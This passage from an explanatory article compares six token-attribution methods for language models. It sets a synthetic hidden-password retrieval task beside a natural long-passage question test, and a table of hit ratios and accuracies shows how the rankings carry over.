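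The known region isn't exact either. The instructions count as relevant, though the model could probably find the password without most of them. The researchers assume the unrelated text has no influence because of how they built the prompt. They could have checked this by replacing it with other text and seeing whether the probability of the password changed.

The same paper also tests six of its methods on natural data. The researchers took questions about long passages, deleted the 95 percent of tokens that each method scored lowest, and had a model answer from the rest. The table shows these results beside those for the hidden message with the 3,000-token prompts, so that the two rankings can be compared. The two columns come from different models of similar size, both from the Qwen family.

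| Method | Hidden message, hit ratio | Natural questions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ABO | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| AT2 | 13.7% | 36.2% |
| AtMan | 12.5% | 34.1% |
| TDD | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Input × gradient | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| GradNorm | 2.9% | 10.1% |

The first three methods keep their ranks, and the rank correlation is 0.77. TDD, which scores tokens by how they shift the model's predictions, no longer leads the two gradient-based methods. The comparison covers only six methods, and the second column comes from a removal test, so it shares that test's weaknesses. Still, the large differences on the artificial task carried over to the natural one, while the smaller ones didn't.
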